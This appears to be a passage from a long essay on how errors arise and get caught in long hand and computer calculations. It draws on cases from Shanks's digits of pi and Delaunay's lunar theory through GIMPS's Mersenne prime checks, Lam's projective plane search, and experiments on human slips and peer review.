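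Shanks had no warning of the error, since no later step of the sum would have come out impossible or contradicted the bad line. He did recheck some of his old work before he published in 1873, because he corrected several errors in the 607-place value, but he kept the faulty terms. Each new digit of pi came from adding a column that included digits from the shifted term, so even if he made no mistakes in 1873, the new places could be right only by luck. All 180 digits from the 528th to the 707th were worthless, although nearly all the digits on his worksheets may have been correct.

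Ferguson, who had a mechanical desk calculator, checked every term several ways. For arctan(1/4), he divided each power by 16 to get the next, then multiplied the result by 4,096, which should give the power three terms earlier. He then divided each power by the odd number in the term's denominator and multiplied back to check the division. After copying the result out for the final addition, he also multiplied the copied figures back, which would have caught Shanks's lost zero.

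Wrench and Smith checked the arctan(1/239) series every hundred decimal places by comparing remainders on division by 10^10 + 1. Such a remainder can easily be found by hand by splitting the number into blocks of ten digits and alternately adding and subtracting the blocks. If a multiplication or division is correct, the remainders satisfy the same equation as the original numbers, modulo 10^10 + 1. A random wrong result passes this test about once in ten billion times, and unlike casting out nines, the test catches swapped neighbouring digits.

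They checked arctan(1/5) differently. Its terms depend on repeating decimals, and in many of these the two halves of the repeating block add up to a row of nines, as 142 and 857 do in 1/7 = 0.142857…. They used this pattern to check the digits where they could, and elsewhere they did the division twice by machine. They also added up the terms twice.

Even so, the 808 digits of pi that they published in 1947 were wrong after the 722nd place. The first printing had no cross-check beyond 710 places, where Ferguson's independent value stopped. When Ferguson extended his calculation, he found errors in Wrench's work, and Wrench found another himself. The 1948 sequel, also titled *A New Approximation to π*, changed 12 digits. Smith's arctan(1/239), the series with the checksum, needed no correction. This is weak evidence for the checksum, because it is only one case and Wrench's series has more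 than three times as many terms. The errors were again just past the last cross-checked digit, as we should expect, because cross-checking removes the earlier ones.

### Delaunay's theory of the Moon

The French astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay spent about twenty years deriving algebraic formulas for the Moon's position under the pull of the Earth and the Sun, and published them in two volumes in 1860 and 1867. The formula for longitude is a sum of hundreds of sines. Each sine's coefficient is a sum of terms, and each term is a fraction multiplied by powers of small quantities, such as the eccentricity of the Moon's orbit and the ratio of the month to the year. A term's order is roughly the number of small quantities multiplied together in it. Higher-order terms affect the result less, but there are many more of them.

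Delaunay first worked on a single expression, the Hamiltonian, which determines how the whole system moves. He transformed it step by step until the awkward angles dropped out. He then substituted the results into separate formulas for the Moon's longitude, latitude and parallax (which gives its distance), and for the slow drifts of its perigee and node. The perigee is where the Moon comes closest to the Earth, and the node is where its path crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. An error in the Hamiltonian can affect all of these formulas, while an error in one sine term of the longitude usually affects only the longitude.

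André Deprit, Jacques Henrard and Arnold Rom, at the Boeing Scientific Research Laboratories, redid Delaunay's lunar theory by computer. In 1970 they reported a single mistake in the Hamiltonian, a faulty addition at order 7, and found it otherwise correct to order 9. The formulas that Delaunay derived from it needed many more corrections. In *Analytical Lunar Ephemeris* (1971), they corrected four terms in the motion of the perigee, three in the motion of the node, 45 in the latitude and 49 in the longitude.

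Deprit and his colleagues found errors in 38 of the 460 sines in Delaunay's longitude and 35 of the 423 in his latitude, or 8.3% of each. They found none in the parallax, which Delaunay had carried only to order 5. The error rate per fraction must be well below 8.3%, since many of the sines have several fractions, but the paper doesn't give the number of fractions. Deprit and his colleagues considered the errors relatively very few.

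The faulty addition explains only a little of this. Deprit and colleagues wrote that it may account for the errors at orders 5 and 7 in the motions of the perigee and the node. Both formulas have −349 where the computer gives −346.5, which suggests a common source. The faulty addition does not explain the 94 corrections to latitude and longitude, most of which look like separate mistakes. One numerator has a single wrong digit (2,056,689 instead of 2,056,609), and another has −9 instead of 9. A few probably come in pairs, such as two longitude terms with −351 and 351 where the computer gives −99 and 99. There were therefore probably fewer than 94 actual slips, but nobody has worked out how many.

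Like Shanks, Delaunay was less accurate when he extended his work. He had planned to compute the longitude to order 7, then added selected terms of orders 8 and 9. The astronomer Henri Andoyer claimed in 1901 that most of these added terms were wrong, and Deprit and his colleagues agreed after a spot check.

They also found an omission that rechecking the arithmetic would not have exposed. Delaunay started the longitude and latitude from expansions that stopped at order 6. Later substitutions produced some terms of order 7, and for those terms he went back and added the pieces he had left out at the start. He did not do this for the other terms of order 7, so the formulas include only some of them.

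The computer check also tested an earlier human correction. In 1897 Ernest Brown had noticed two errors in the motion of the node. He corrected one properly, but for the other he changed Delaunay's numerator from 73,423 to 73,413, while the computer gives 72,873.

Deprit's team compared their program's output with Delaunay's printed formulas to check the program, not to audit Delaunay. This was less work than writing another test. The two agreed on more than nine in ten of the sine terms, and because the team had used a different method, this agreement supported the program as much as it supported Delaunay. At the time, people were still using Delaunay's formulas for the outer moons of Jupiter and for spacecraft in orbit around the Moon.

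### Meissel's primes

In 1885 the astronomer Ernst Meissel published a count of the primes below a billion, 50,847,478, which he had calculated without listing them. His method starts with the count of numbers below a billion that are not divisible by any of the first 168 primes, then subtracts those that are products of two larger primes. To find the starting count, he had to split the problem repeatedly into smaller ones of the same kind.

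In the late 1950s, Lehmer repeated Meissel's count of the primes below a billion on an IBM 701 computer and found 50,847,534, which is 56 more than Meissel had (*On the Exact Number of Primes Less Than a Given Limit*). He found that Meissel's starting count was 57 too small and that the quantity Meissel subtracted from it was off by one. The second error must have partly offset the first, since the final difference was 56. Lehmer got the same total from two versions of the formula, and his count for the last million numbers below a billion matched a separate study of that range.

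Checking the count against an estimate would not have revealed Meissel's error. Riemann's approximation to the number of primes, the most accurate in Lehmer's comparison at this size, gives about 50,847,455. Meissel's wrong count differs from that by 23, and the correct count differs by 79.

Writers attributed the wrong number to N. P. Bertelsen, who had counted primes in the 1890s. MathWorld's *Bertelsen's number* lists textbooks that still printed it around 1980, some twenty years after Lehmer corrected it. One of these, by Davis and Hersh, has the wrong value on page 175 and the right one in a table on page 213.

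Lehmer's computer confirmed Bertelsen's own counts of the primes below 20 million and below 90 million. It also confirmed Meissel's count of 5,761,455 primes below 100 million, as Bertelsen had. Hand counts of this length could therefore be exactly right, though Meissel's was a correction of his own earlier figure.

### Squares and groups

When people count mathematical objects, they typically err by missing a case or counting one twice. A Latin square of order n is an n × n grid of n symbols in which each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. McKay, Meynert and Myrvold write in *Small Latin Squares, Quasigroups and Loops* that the counting of these squares has a long history, "unfortunately beset by many published errors".

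Euler and Cayley knew that there are 56 reduced Latin squares of order 5, but Percy MacMahon later used a different method and got the number wrong. M. Frolov correctly counted 9,408 reduced squares of order 6, then gave a wrong count for order 7. Gaston Tarry also counted order 6 correctly, but Jacob later got it wrong. Tarry sorted the squares of order 6 into 17 types. Thomas Clausen had apparently found the same number nearly sixty years earlier, and modern computer counts also give 17.

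H. W. Norton found 146 classes of Latin squares of order 7 in 1939. Two squares belong to the same class if rearranging rows, columns and symbols, or exchanging their roles, turns one into the other. Norton acknowledged that his method was incomplete. Albert Sade later found more squares than Norton's classes could contain and traced the difference to one missing class, so the correct number is 147. Norton also had 562 classes under a finer classification, which splits the missing class into two, so the correct number there is 564. Brown announced 563, possibly because he added one instead of two, and McKay and colleagues found authors still quoting Brown's number decades later.

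Norton's omission did not affect all his results. He also enumerated the orthogonal Latin squares of order 7 by hand, and *Enumeration of MOLS of small order* (Egan and Wanless, 2014) reports a computer enumeration that matches his. Two Latin squares are orthogonal if laying one on top of the other produces every ordered pair of symbols exactly once. The squares in the class he missed presumably have no orthogonal partners.

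Sade, who had caught Norton's mistake, gave a square of order 10 with a certain combination of symmetries and wrongly claimed that no smaller square had it. *Enumeration of Latin squares with conjugate symmetry* (2021) gives 11 classes of squares of order 9 that do. The error came to light because two of the paper's totals, 13,899 and 13,910, differed when they should have been equal if Sade was right.

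Hand-made lists of small groups also contained errors. A group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which doing one operation after another always gives an operation in the set and every operation can be undone. Arthur Cayley began listing all groups of a given size in 1854, and Besche, Eick and O'Brien (2001) describe the history since then as "long and somewhat chequered". For example, *String C-groups from groups of order 2^m and exponent at least 2^(m−3)* (2016) reports that A. M. McKelden's list of a family of 18 groups includes one group twice under different descriptions and omits another. The list still has the right total, so checking only the number of groups would not have revealed the errors.

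Later lists also contain omissions. *The perfect groups of order up to two million* (2021) rechecked a 1989 classification of the perfect groups, a kind of group that cannot be reduced to simpler commutative pieces. The recomputation found five groups that the classification had missed, in addition to two that Jack Schmidt had found in 2005. The paper attributes the five omissions to clerical error and confirms all the other results. The new program avoids special methods for particular cases, partly because each one is another chance to leave something out.

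Computer calculations have also contained errors. Besche, Eick and O'Brien announced that there are 49,910,529,484 groups of order at most 2000, about 99% of which have order 1024. In 2002 they published the number for order 1024 as 49,487,365,422. *Dihedralizing the quaternions* (2023) notes in a footnote that a correction appeared in 2022. McKay and his colleagues, aware of past errors in their subject, did as much of their computation as possible twice.

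## Computing offices and projects that did the work twice

In the 1760s the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne organised a network of people who calculated at home and gave each month's calculations to two of them. Others have since repeated long calculations in much the same way. Their records show when a second run works as a check, and when a check that takes less work can replace it.

### The Nautical Almanac

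Sailors could find their longitude by measuring the angle between the Moon and a star, then working out the time at Greenwich when the angle would be the same. Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, began to publish the angles in advance in the yearly *Nautical Almanac* of 1767, which cut the sailor's calculation from over four hours to about 30 minutes. In a 2005 talk, printed in the Computer Conservation Society's bulletin, the historian Mary Croarken described how he produced the almanac. One entry could require 12 look-ups in other tables and 14 arithmetical operations, and one wrong digit could put a ship 60 miles out of position.

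Maskelyne's workers, whom he called computers, were mostly schoolmasters, clergymen and surveyors. He sent them all the same books and rules of calculation. Two computers calculated the same tables, and a third person, the comparer, checked their results against each other and wrote to them about any discrepancy. Since both computers followed the same rules, they could make the same systematic mistake, so the comparer calculated some typical values himself.

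In 1770 a comparer, Malachy Hitchens, noticed that the tables from Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins were too similar. The two men, who both lived in London and went to the same coffee house, had been copying from each other. Copying turned one man's slips into common-cause errors, in the terms of the earlier model, so comparing the two sets of tables could not catch them. Maskelyne fired both men and demanded payment for the extra work they had caused Hitchens. From then on he tried to pair computers who lived far apart.

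Maskelyne didn't always know who was doing the work. In 1773 he hired John Edwards, a preacher, at £6 5s per month of tables. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*, John's wife Mary did nearly all the work. This came out in 1784, when John died and she asked to continue. At John's rate, a second computer added £75 a year to the cost of the Almanac, before the comparer's pay. Baker, Dunn and colleagues also describe rising costs in *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (2025).

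Croarken gives no count of the errors that remained, but says the Almanac had an enviable reputation for accuracy. Every year Maskelyne compared it with its French counterpart and published corrections, and the French list of corrections was usually longer. This comparison could not reveal mistakes that appeared in both.

### The method of differences

Maskelyne had one computer calculate the Moon's position at noon on each day and another calculate it at midnight, rather than having both calculate every value. The comparer merged the two lists and checked them by taking differences, which needs only subtraction.

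For example, a table of cubes might have one mistake, 126 instead of 125. Each first difference is an entry minus the one above it, each second difference is a first difference minus the one above it, and so on.

| n | n³ as written | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | | |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 12 | |
| 4 | 64 | 37 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 126 | 62 | 25 | 7 |
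| 6 | 216 | 90 | 28 | 3 |
| 7 | 343 | 127 | 37 | 9 |
| 8 | 512 | 169 | 42 | 5 |
| 9 | 729 | 217 | 48 | 6 |

The third differences of the true cubes are all 6, but four here are off by 1, −3, 3 and −1. Each third difference depends on four consecutive entries, and 126 is the only entry used in all four wrong ones, so it must be the mistake.

The Moon's position changes smoothly, though not by a simple formula like n³, so its sixth differences should change smoothly too. An error of one unit in a single entry changes seven of the sixth differences, the middle one by 20 units. If the midnight computer's results were all one unit too high, his own list would still look smooth, but every sixth difference of the merged list would be off by 32 units, alternately up and down. Merging the lists therefore exposed some systematic errors that neither computer could have found by differencing his own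 work.

The method misses two kinds of error. If both computers' results are too high by the same amount, the subtraction removes the excess. The method also magnifies ordinary rounding, which typically changes a sixth difference by about 9 units, so an error of one unit in the last digit is easy to miss.

Differencing takes six subtractions per entry, much less work than calculating the entry again. People can also do this mechanical check on their own work, and Croarken reports that Maskelyne's computers did so before posting their tables.

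### De Prony's logarithms

The method also works in reverse to extend a correct table of cubes. Adding 6 to the last second difference, 48, gives 54. Adding 54 to the last first difference, 217, gives 271, and adding 271 to 729 gives 1,000, the next cube. Someone who can only add can therefore fill in a long table.

Gaspard de Prony, the director of the French land survey office, used this idea for the largest set of logarithm tables of his time. The Revolution had introduced a new division of the circle, which required new tables of angles. Peaucelle (2012) dates the calculation to 1794–1797. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a small group of trained calculators worked out the starting values and differences, and some 60 to 80 others did the additions. Most of those doing the additions knew little arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, but Charles Babbage later reported that they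 usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

Denis Roegel's *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (2011) comes with 47 volumes of recalculated tables that follow the structure of the originals. The volume *logarithmes des nombres de 10000 à 25000* gives 14-place logarithms, with an exact value every 200 numbers and the rest filled in from four to six levels of differences. Each stretch of 200 is a serial chain that is very sensitive to early errors. If the fourth difference at the start is wrong by one unit in its last place, the logarithm 200 steps later is wrong by about 65 million such units. The next exact value therefore checks the whole stretch, much like the segment checks described earlier, but it does not protect against a slip in copying out the finished figures, like Shanks's lost zero.

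De Prony also had two separate groups do the additions, so their manuscripts could be compared. If both groups started from the same exact values, a comparison could not detect an error in those values.

There is no good record of how many errors survived, partly because few people ever used the tables, most of which stayed in manuscript. *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) presents the project as a white elephant that used up a great deal of money and work and led to very little.

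The Scottish mathematician Edward Sang later separated his two calculations more thoroughly. In *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*, he describes a table of 28-place logarithms in which he calculated the logarithm of each prime number twice, from two different sets of other primes. For example, 7² = 49 is close to 50 = 2 × 5², and 7⁴ = 2,401 is close to 2,400 = 2⁵ × 3 × 5². Either fact can be used to calculate the logarithm of 7 from the logarithms of smaller primes and a small correction. A mistake in one calculation is very unlikely to produce the same wrong digits as a mistake in the other.

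### Six errors in almost every table

Most makers of logarithm tables calculated far less than this and copied instead, often from the table Adriaan Vlacq published in 1628. Sang compared 10,000 of Vlacq's logarithms with his own and found 42 errors, about one in 240, which people had missed for two and a half centuries.

In the 1820s the survey of Ireland needed 250 sets of logarithm tables, and its officers compared thirteen tables published in London over two hundred years with others from the Continent and China. Charles Babbage, in *Notice respecting some errors common to many tables of logarithms* (1827), reported that the same six errors appeared in almost all of them. People calculating independently would almost never make the same six mistakes, so the errors must have been copied from a common source. A majority vote among the tables would have confirmed all six wrong values, and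 the comparison could expose them only because a few tables did not contain them.

Babbage then made his own logarithm table, for numbers up to 108,000, with the same weakness. Trinity College Dublin's *Table of the logarithms of the natural numbers from 1 to 108000* explains that he compared many existing tables and checked where they differed. This method would miss errors that the tables shared. Roegel names the tables of Callet and Vlacq among Babbage's sources, and notes that each new edition up to 1889 corrected errors in earlier ones.

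### The search for Mersenne primes

Volunteers in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) have used their own computers since 1996 to look for primes of the form 2^P − 1. Until 2018 they tested each candidate with the Lucas–Lehmer test. The test starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the current number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder on division by 2^P − 1. The candidate is prime exactly when the remainder after P − 2 rounds is 0. For 2^7 − 1 = 127, the sequence is 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0, so 127 is prime.

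The largest prime that GIMPS has found, 2^136,279,841 − 1, has 41 million digits. Testing it takes 136 million rounds, each using the result of the one before. A single fault spoils the rest of the run and almost certainly leaves a nonzero remainder, which is also the result for a number that isn't prime. A fault could therefore make GIMPS miss a prime without anyone noticing.

GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* puts the historical error rate at about 1.5% for Lucas–Lehmer runs in which the software reported no serious error, and about 50% for runs in which it did. Rounding causes some of these reports. The software squares huge numbers using approximate arithmetic, rounds each result to the nearest whole number, and reports an error if any result was more than 0.4 away. If a typical run had 50 million squarings, a 1.5% error rate means one faulty squaring in about 3.3 billion. Shanks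 made one known error in about 200,000 single-digit operations.

For over twenty years GIMPS dealt with this by running every test again on another computer, usually about eight years later, and comparing the last 64 bits of the two final remainders. Two unrelated faults would give the same 64 bits about once in 18 billion billion times. When the two runs disagree, GIMPS runs a third test (Prime-Wiki, *Triple check*). At a 1.5% error rate, this happens for about 3% of candidates.

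A fault in the software would be a common-cause error, so GIMPS also shifts the digits of the starting number by a random amount in each run. The squaring code then works on completely different data, but the correct answer stays the same. GIMPS checks a claimed new prime more thoroughly. After a volunteer's computers found the 2024 prime, it spent a week confirming the result with several programs on several kinds of hardware.

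The second run doubled the computing and caused a long delay. GIMPS found the Mersenne prime with exponent 77,232,917 at the end of 2017, but could not be sure until September 2025 that it had missed no smaller one. By then the volunteers had tested all exponents below about 140 million once, but had verified only those below about 80 million.

In August 2017 Robert Gerbicz proposed a way to catch hardware faults with less computation, according to Prime-Wiki's *Gerbicz error checking*. His check requires a chain of pure squarings, without the subtraction of 2, so GIMPS changed its first test in 2018. The new test starts with 3 and squares it P times, and if 2^P − 1 is prime, the final remainder must be 9. For 127 (P = 7), the sequence is 3, 9, 81, 84, 71, 88, 124, 9.

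The check works as follows for the first six squarings:

1. Store every second value: 3, 81, 71 and 124.
2. Multiply the first three and take the remainder on division by 127, which is 108.
3. Multiply the last three and take the remainder, which is 19.
4. Each stored value is the previous one squared twice, so squaring 108 twice must give 19. It does, by way of 107.

Suppose the computer had produced 85 instead of 84. The stored values would have been 3, 81, 113 and 62, and the two products would have been 27 and 50. Squaring 27 twice gives 73, not 50, so the check would have failed.

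The check saves little work in this small example, but it saves more in longer computations. If the computer stores a value every 1,000 squarings and runs the check every million, the check adds about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 squarings per million, or 0.2%. When the check fails, the run can resume from the last verified value. GIMPS considers results with this check more than 99.999% reliable. It still continued to run every test twice, because the check did not rule out a faulty program or a volunteer who forged a result.

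Krzysztof Pietrzak's method removed the need for the second run. Suppose a volunteer claims that squaring x a million times gives y. He must also supply m, the value after half a million squarings. This splits his claim into two, that half a million squarings take x to m and that another half a million take m to y. The verifier picks a random number r and combines these into one claim, that half a million squarings take x^r × m to m^r × y. If either original claim is false, the combined one is almost certainly false too. Each round halves the remaining squarings, so after eight rounds the verifier has to do only 1/256 of the original million, about 0.4%.

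GIMPS adopted these proofs in 2020 and says that verifying one takes less than 0.5% of the work of another run. It estimates that the proofs will nearly double the number of candidates it can test in the long run. In April 2021 it stopped assigning first-time Lucas–Lehmer tests and said that the proofs had already made tens of thousands of future double-checks unnecessary.

| Check | Extra computing | Errors it can find |
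|---|---|---|
| Second run, with a random shift | 100% | hardware faults, most software faults |
| Gerbicz check | about 0.2% | hardware faults |
| Proof | under 0.5% to verify | hardware faults, most software faults, forged results |

### The projective plane of order 10

GIMPS could compare 64 bits from each of two runs. When a search finds nothing, a second search gives much less to compare, because a program that overlooks cases also finds nothing.

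A projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two lines meet in exactly one point and any two points lie on exactly one line. Its order is one less than the number of points on each line. Planes of order 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 exist, and there is none of order 6. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, so it can be written as a 111 × 111 grid with a 1 wherever a point lies on a line.

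In 1989 Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz completed a computer search that found no projective plane of order 10. Theory and earlier searches had shown that any such plane would contain 24,675 special sets of 19 points. Each set fixes part of the grid that records which points lie on which lines. Lam's team listed 639,624 essentially different ways to start filling in the grid and found by computer that none could be completed. The search took about two years on one computer and another three months on a Cray supercomputer.

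Lam accepted that two or three hardware errors had probably gone undetected in a calculation of this size, but he argued that they hardly mattered. A plane would give rise to 24,675 starting grids, and the program would have to miss it at every one. In the worst case, all of these would be versions of the same grid, and the errors would only have to hit one particular run out of more than half a million. With three random errors, the chance of this is about 5 in a million. This reasoning applies only to random hardware faults, and a mistake in the program could affect any number of runs.

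In 2011 D. J. Roy repeated the search with a different program and also found no plane. Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, did the search a third time and also compared the intermediate counts. The totals differed in eight of the 45 cases into which Lam's team had divided the starting grids. Lam's count was too high in seven of them, by 2,631 in all, and too low by 2,082 in the eighth. These differences nearly cancel, so the overall totals differ by only 549, less than 0.1%.

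The seven high counts are probably harmless, since searching the same grid twice cannot make the program miss a plane. The low count is more worrying because, if the published number reflects what the program did, the program never examined about a quarter of the grids in that case. Nobody can check this, because the code and data no longer exist. By Lam's argument, though, the original search would have missed a plane only if all of the plane's starting grids were among the unexamined ones, and the new search covered those and found no plane.

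Roy's total matched neither of the others. *Can We Trust the Machine?* (Bright, 2026), a talk on auditing computer proofs, shows a partly completed plane that Roy's search had supposedly ruled out. The 1989 and 2011 searches therefore both reached the right answer despite mistakes in their reported results, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

To avoid asking anyone to trust a third search program, Bright and his colleagues translated each part of the problem into a formula in Boolean logic and gave it to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that looks for a way to make such a formula true. When there is none, the solver writes out a list of deductions that ends in a contradiction, and a much simpler program can check each deduction. These proofs total about 110 tebibytes. The search took about two years of processor time, slightly less than Roy's, and checking the proofs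 took 3.8 years.

A mechanical check can therefore take more computing than the work itself. GIMPS can verify a run with less than 0.5% of the run's computing because the squarings can be combined, but nobody has found a similar shortcut for Lam's search. The extra computing made the check independent of the search code, which had some error in both earlier searches.

The same approach has confirmed other results. In 1992 Brendan McKay and Zhang Ke Min showed by computer search that in any group of 28 people there are either three who all know each other or eight who are all strangers. Bright reports a 5.8-gibibyte proof of this, which took six hours to check. In both projects, people still have to trust that the formulas correctly express the mathematical problem. For the projective plane, they must also trust several theoretical results, including one from 1974, that nobody has checked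 by computer.

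## Experiments on human slips, fatigue and checking

The records of the almanac offices and of GIMPS show which errors a second run caught, but not how often people made errors before anyone checked. Experimenters can measure both this rate and the share of errors a check finds, because they know the right answers in advance. But most of their tasks were short, and most of their participants were students or medical reviewers, so their numbers don't transfer directly to a long proof or calculation.

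### How often people slip

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected error rates from many fields to understand mistakes in spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) gives a rate of about 1 in 200 for simple acts such as flipping switches, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 20 for harder ones such as writing a line of code. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) uses such studies to estimate that 1% to 5% of spreadsheet cells contain errors.

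Audits of spreadsheets in actual use give roughly similar results. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that Panko combined 13 studies in 2005 and found at least one error in 94% of 88 spreadsheets. In the 43 spreadsheets for which he had a cell count, an average of 5.2% of cells were wrong. If errors were independent, a total that depends on 100 cells would be wrong 63% of the time at a 1% error rate, and over 99% of the time at 5%.

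But cell errors are not independent. In another 50 spreadsheets, each mistake affected about ten cells on average, presumably because people copy formulas down a column. If the same was true of Panko's sample, an error rate of 5.2% of cells would mean about one separate mistake per 200 cells.

Shanks's checking left about one known error per 200,000 digit operations, a thousandth of the rate at which people slip when flipping switches. If he had slipped once in 200 operations, his checks would have had to catch 99.9% of the slips, which is hard to believe because they missed a lost zero. His unchecked rate was probably far below the laboratory figures, since he had practised for years and multiplying two digits takes less thought than writing a spreadsheet formula. Panko's error rates for code and formulas may be a better guide to the steps of a new proof, which are also being written for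 the first time.

### Reading again and typing again

Panko (2008) argues in *Thinking is Bad* that people are unaware of most of their errors and overestimate their ability to find them. This suggests that rereading one's own work is a weak check, and data-entry experiments support that conclusion.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of typing 30 data sheets into a computer. One group typed the data once. A second group typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper (visual checking). The third typed everything twice, and software pointed out where the two versions differed (double entry). Double entry was significantly more accurate than visual checking.

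In a separate trial, Hensley, Grob and Barchard (2011), in *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking*, found that visual checking left 14 times as many errors in the data as the better method. If the groups started with similar numbers of errors, the better method must have removed at least 93% of them, even if visual checking caught none.

One person can do double entry alone, because someone who hits a wrong key will rarely hit the same wrong key in the same place the second time, and software can compare the two versions without any judgement. But someone who misreads a handwritten 7 as a 1 may do so both times, and the comparison will then miss the error. Copying digits is much like typing data, so these results probably carry over well to hand computation.

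These results carry over less well to proofs, because an author who writes out a proof twice will normally use the same argument, including any gap in it.

### Time on task

Long jobs also make people tired and bored. Psychologists have studied a narrower effect, the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse over time at noticing rare signals. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully watch a screen. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. Over a two-hour session, they caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and a little under three-quarters in each later half-hour.

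If a checker's attention faded in the same way, the share of errors missed would rise from about 15% to about 27%, then stay there. The length of work with an even chance of being error-free would fall by almost half. That drop matters, but it is small compared with the difference between a thousand steps and a million.

Mackworth's volunteers could not change the pace or take a break, and had nothing to do between signals. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that experimenters largely create the vigilance decrement by imposing such conditions. A person who calculates by choice sets the pace and has to act at every step, so the clock test is poor evidence that their error rate would climb in the same way. The decrement also appears within half an hour, whereas Shanks's known errors came after months of accurate work. Refereeing is more like the clock test because a referee looks for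 rare errors in a long text, but a referee can stop and continue the next day.

### Errors planted in medical papers

In the 1990s Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from the reviewers nor asking the reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed the number of errors found.

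In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers. They planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Training some reviewers between papers helped only slightly. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, likewise concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

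Reviewers varied considerably in thoroughness. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 in the number of errors each reviewer found in the first paper. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of finding each error.

Some errors were also much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, meaning that patients were not assigned fairly by chance to the treatment and comparison groups. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with less than 40% of those who did not.

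A reviewer may notice an error and not report it, especially after finding a reason to reject the paper, so 29% probably understates what reviewers noticed. Flaws in the design of a medical trial are also not much like false steps in a proof. A mathematician who follows an argument line by line may get stuck at a false step, while a reader of a medical paper can easily read past a bad design. But the referees Greiffenhagen interviewed mostly did not read line by line, so the medical figures may be roughly right for them.

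### When mathematicians judge the same proof

Researchers have given mathematicians much shorter texts and asked whether they were valid proofs. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians an argument in undergraduate calculus, and they disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to a particular flaw.

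Mathematicians may disagree about proofs less than some evidence suggests. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) gave 94 mathematicians five arguments to judge. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. There was strong consensus on typical proofs that used standard methods.

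In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged six arguments attributed to either colleagues or undergraduates, and their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. The sample is small, but the result suggests one way for several referees to miss the same error. If a well-known author's name makes one referee less suspicious, it probably does the same to the others.

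These mathematicians read short arguments on familiar subjects and knew they were being asked to judge validity. They still disagreed about a calculus proof, so referees of a long paper at the edge of current knowledge seem likely to disagree more often about whether a missing step is a gap.

### How many reviewers would be enough?

If each reviewer finds a fraction d of the errors independently of the others, a fraction (1 − d)^k survives k reviewers. The middle column of the table below uses d = 29%, from the first paper in Schroter and colleagues' trial. The last column has nearly the same average but assumes, only for illustration, that half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and that each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding an easy error and a 7% chance of finding a hard one.

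| Share of errors to find | Reviewers needed, all errors equally hard | Reviewers needed, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 23 |
| 99% | 14 | 54 |
| 99.9% | 21 | 86 |

A mathematics paper usually gets one referee. Even in the middle column, a clerk who makes one mistake in 10,000 operations would need 15 reviewers to have a 50% chance of a million operations with no remaining errors.

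In the last column, the reviewers still work separately. More of them are needed only because they all find the same errors hard. After seven reviewers, fewer than 1% of the easy errors remain, but 60% of the hard ones do, and each further reviewer finds only 7% of the hard errors that are left.

Calculations about double-checking often assume that checkers miss few errors. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) describes an article on medication errors which calculates that an independent second check reduces an error rate of 5% to 0.25%. That is 5% of 5%, so the calculation assumes that the second person misses only one error in 20, and that these misses are unrelated to the first person's mistakes. With a checker who finds 29% of errors, the rate would fall only to about 3.6%.

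### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. They were interested in N-version programming, in which several people or teams write programs from the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. The votes come from different programs instead of repeated runs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program without discussing it with the others. The program had to decide from simulated radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor, which meant evaluating 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each program had to pass 200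 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared their output with that of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

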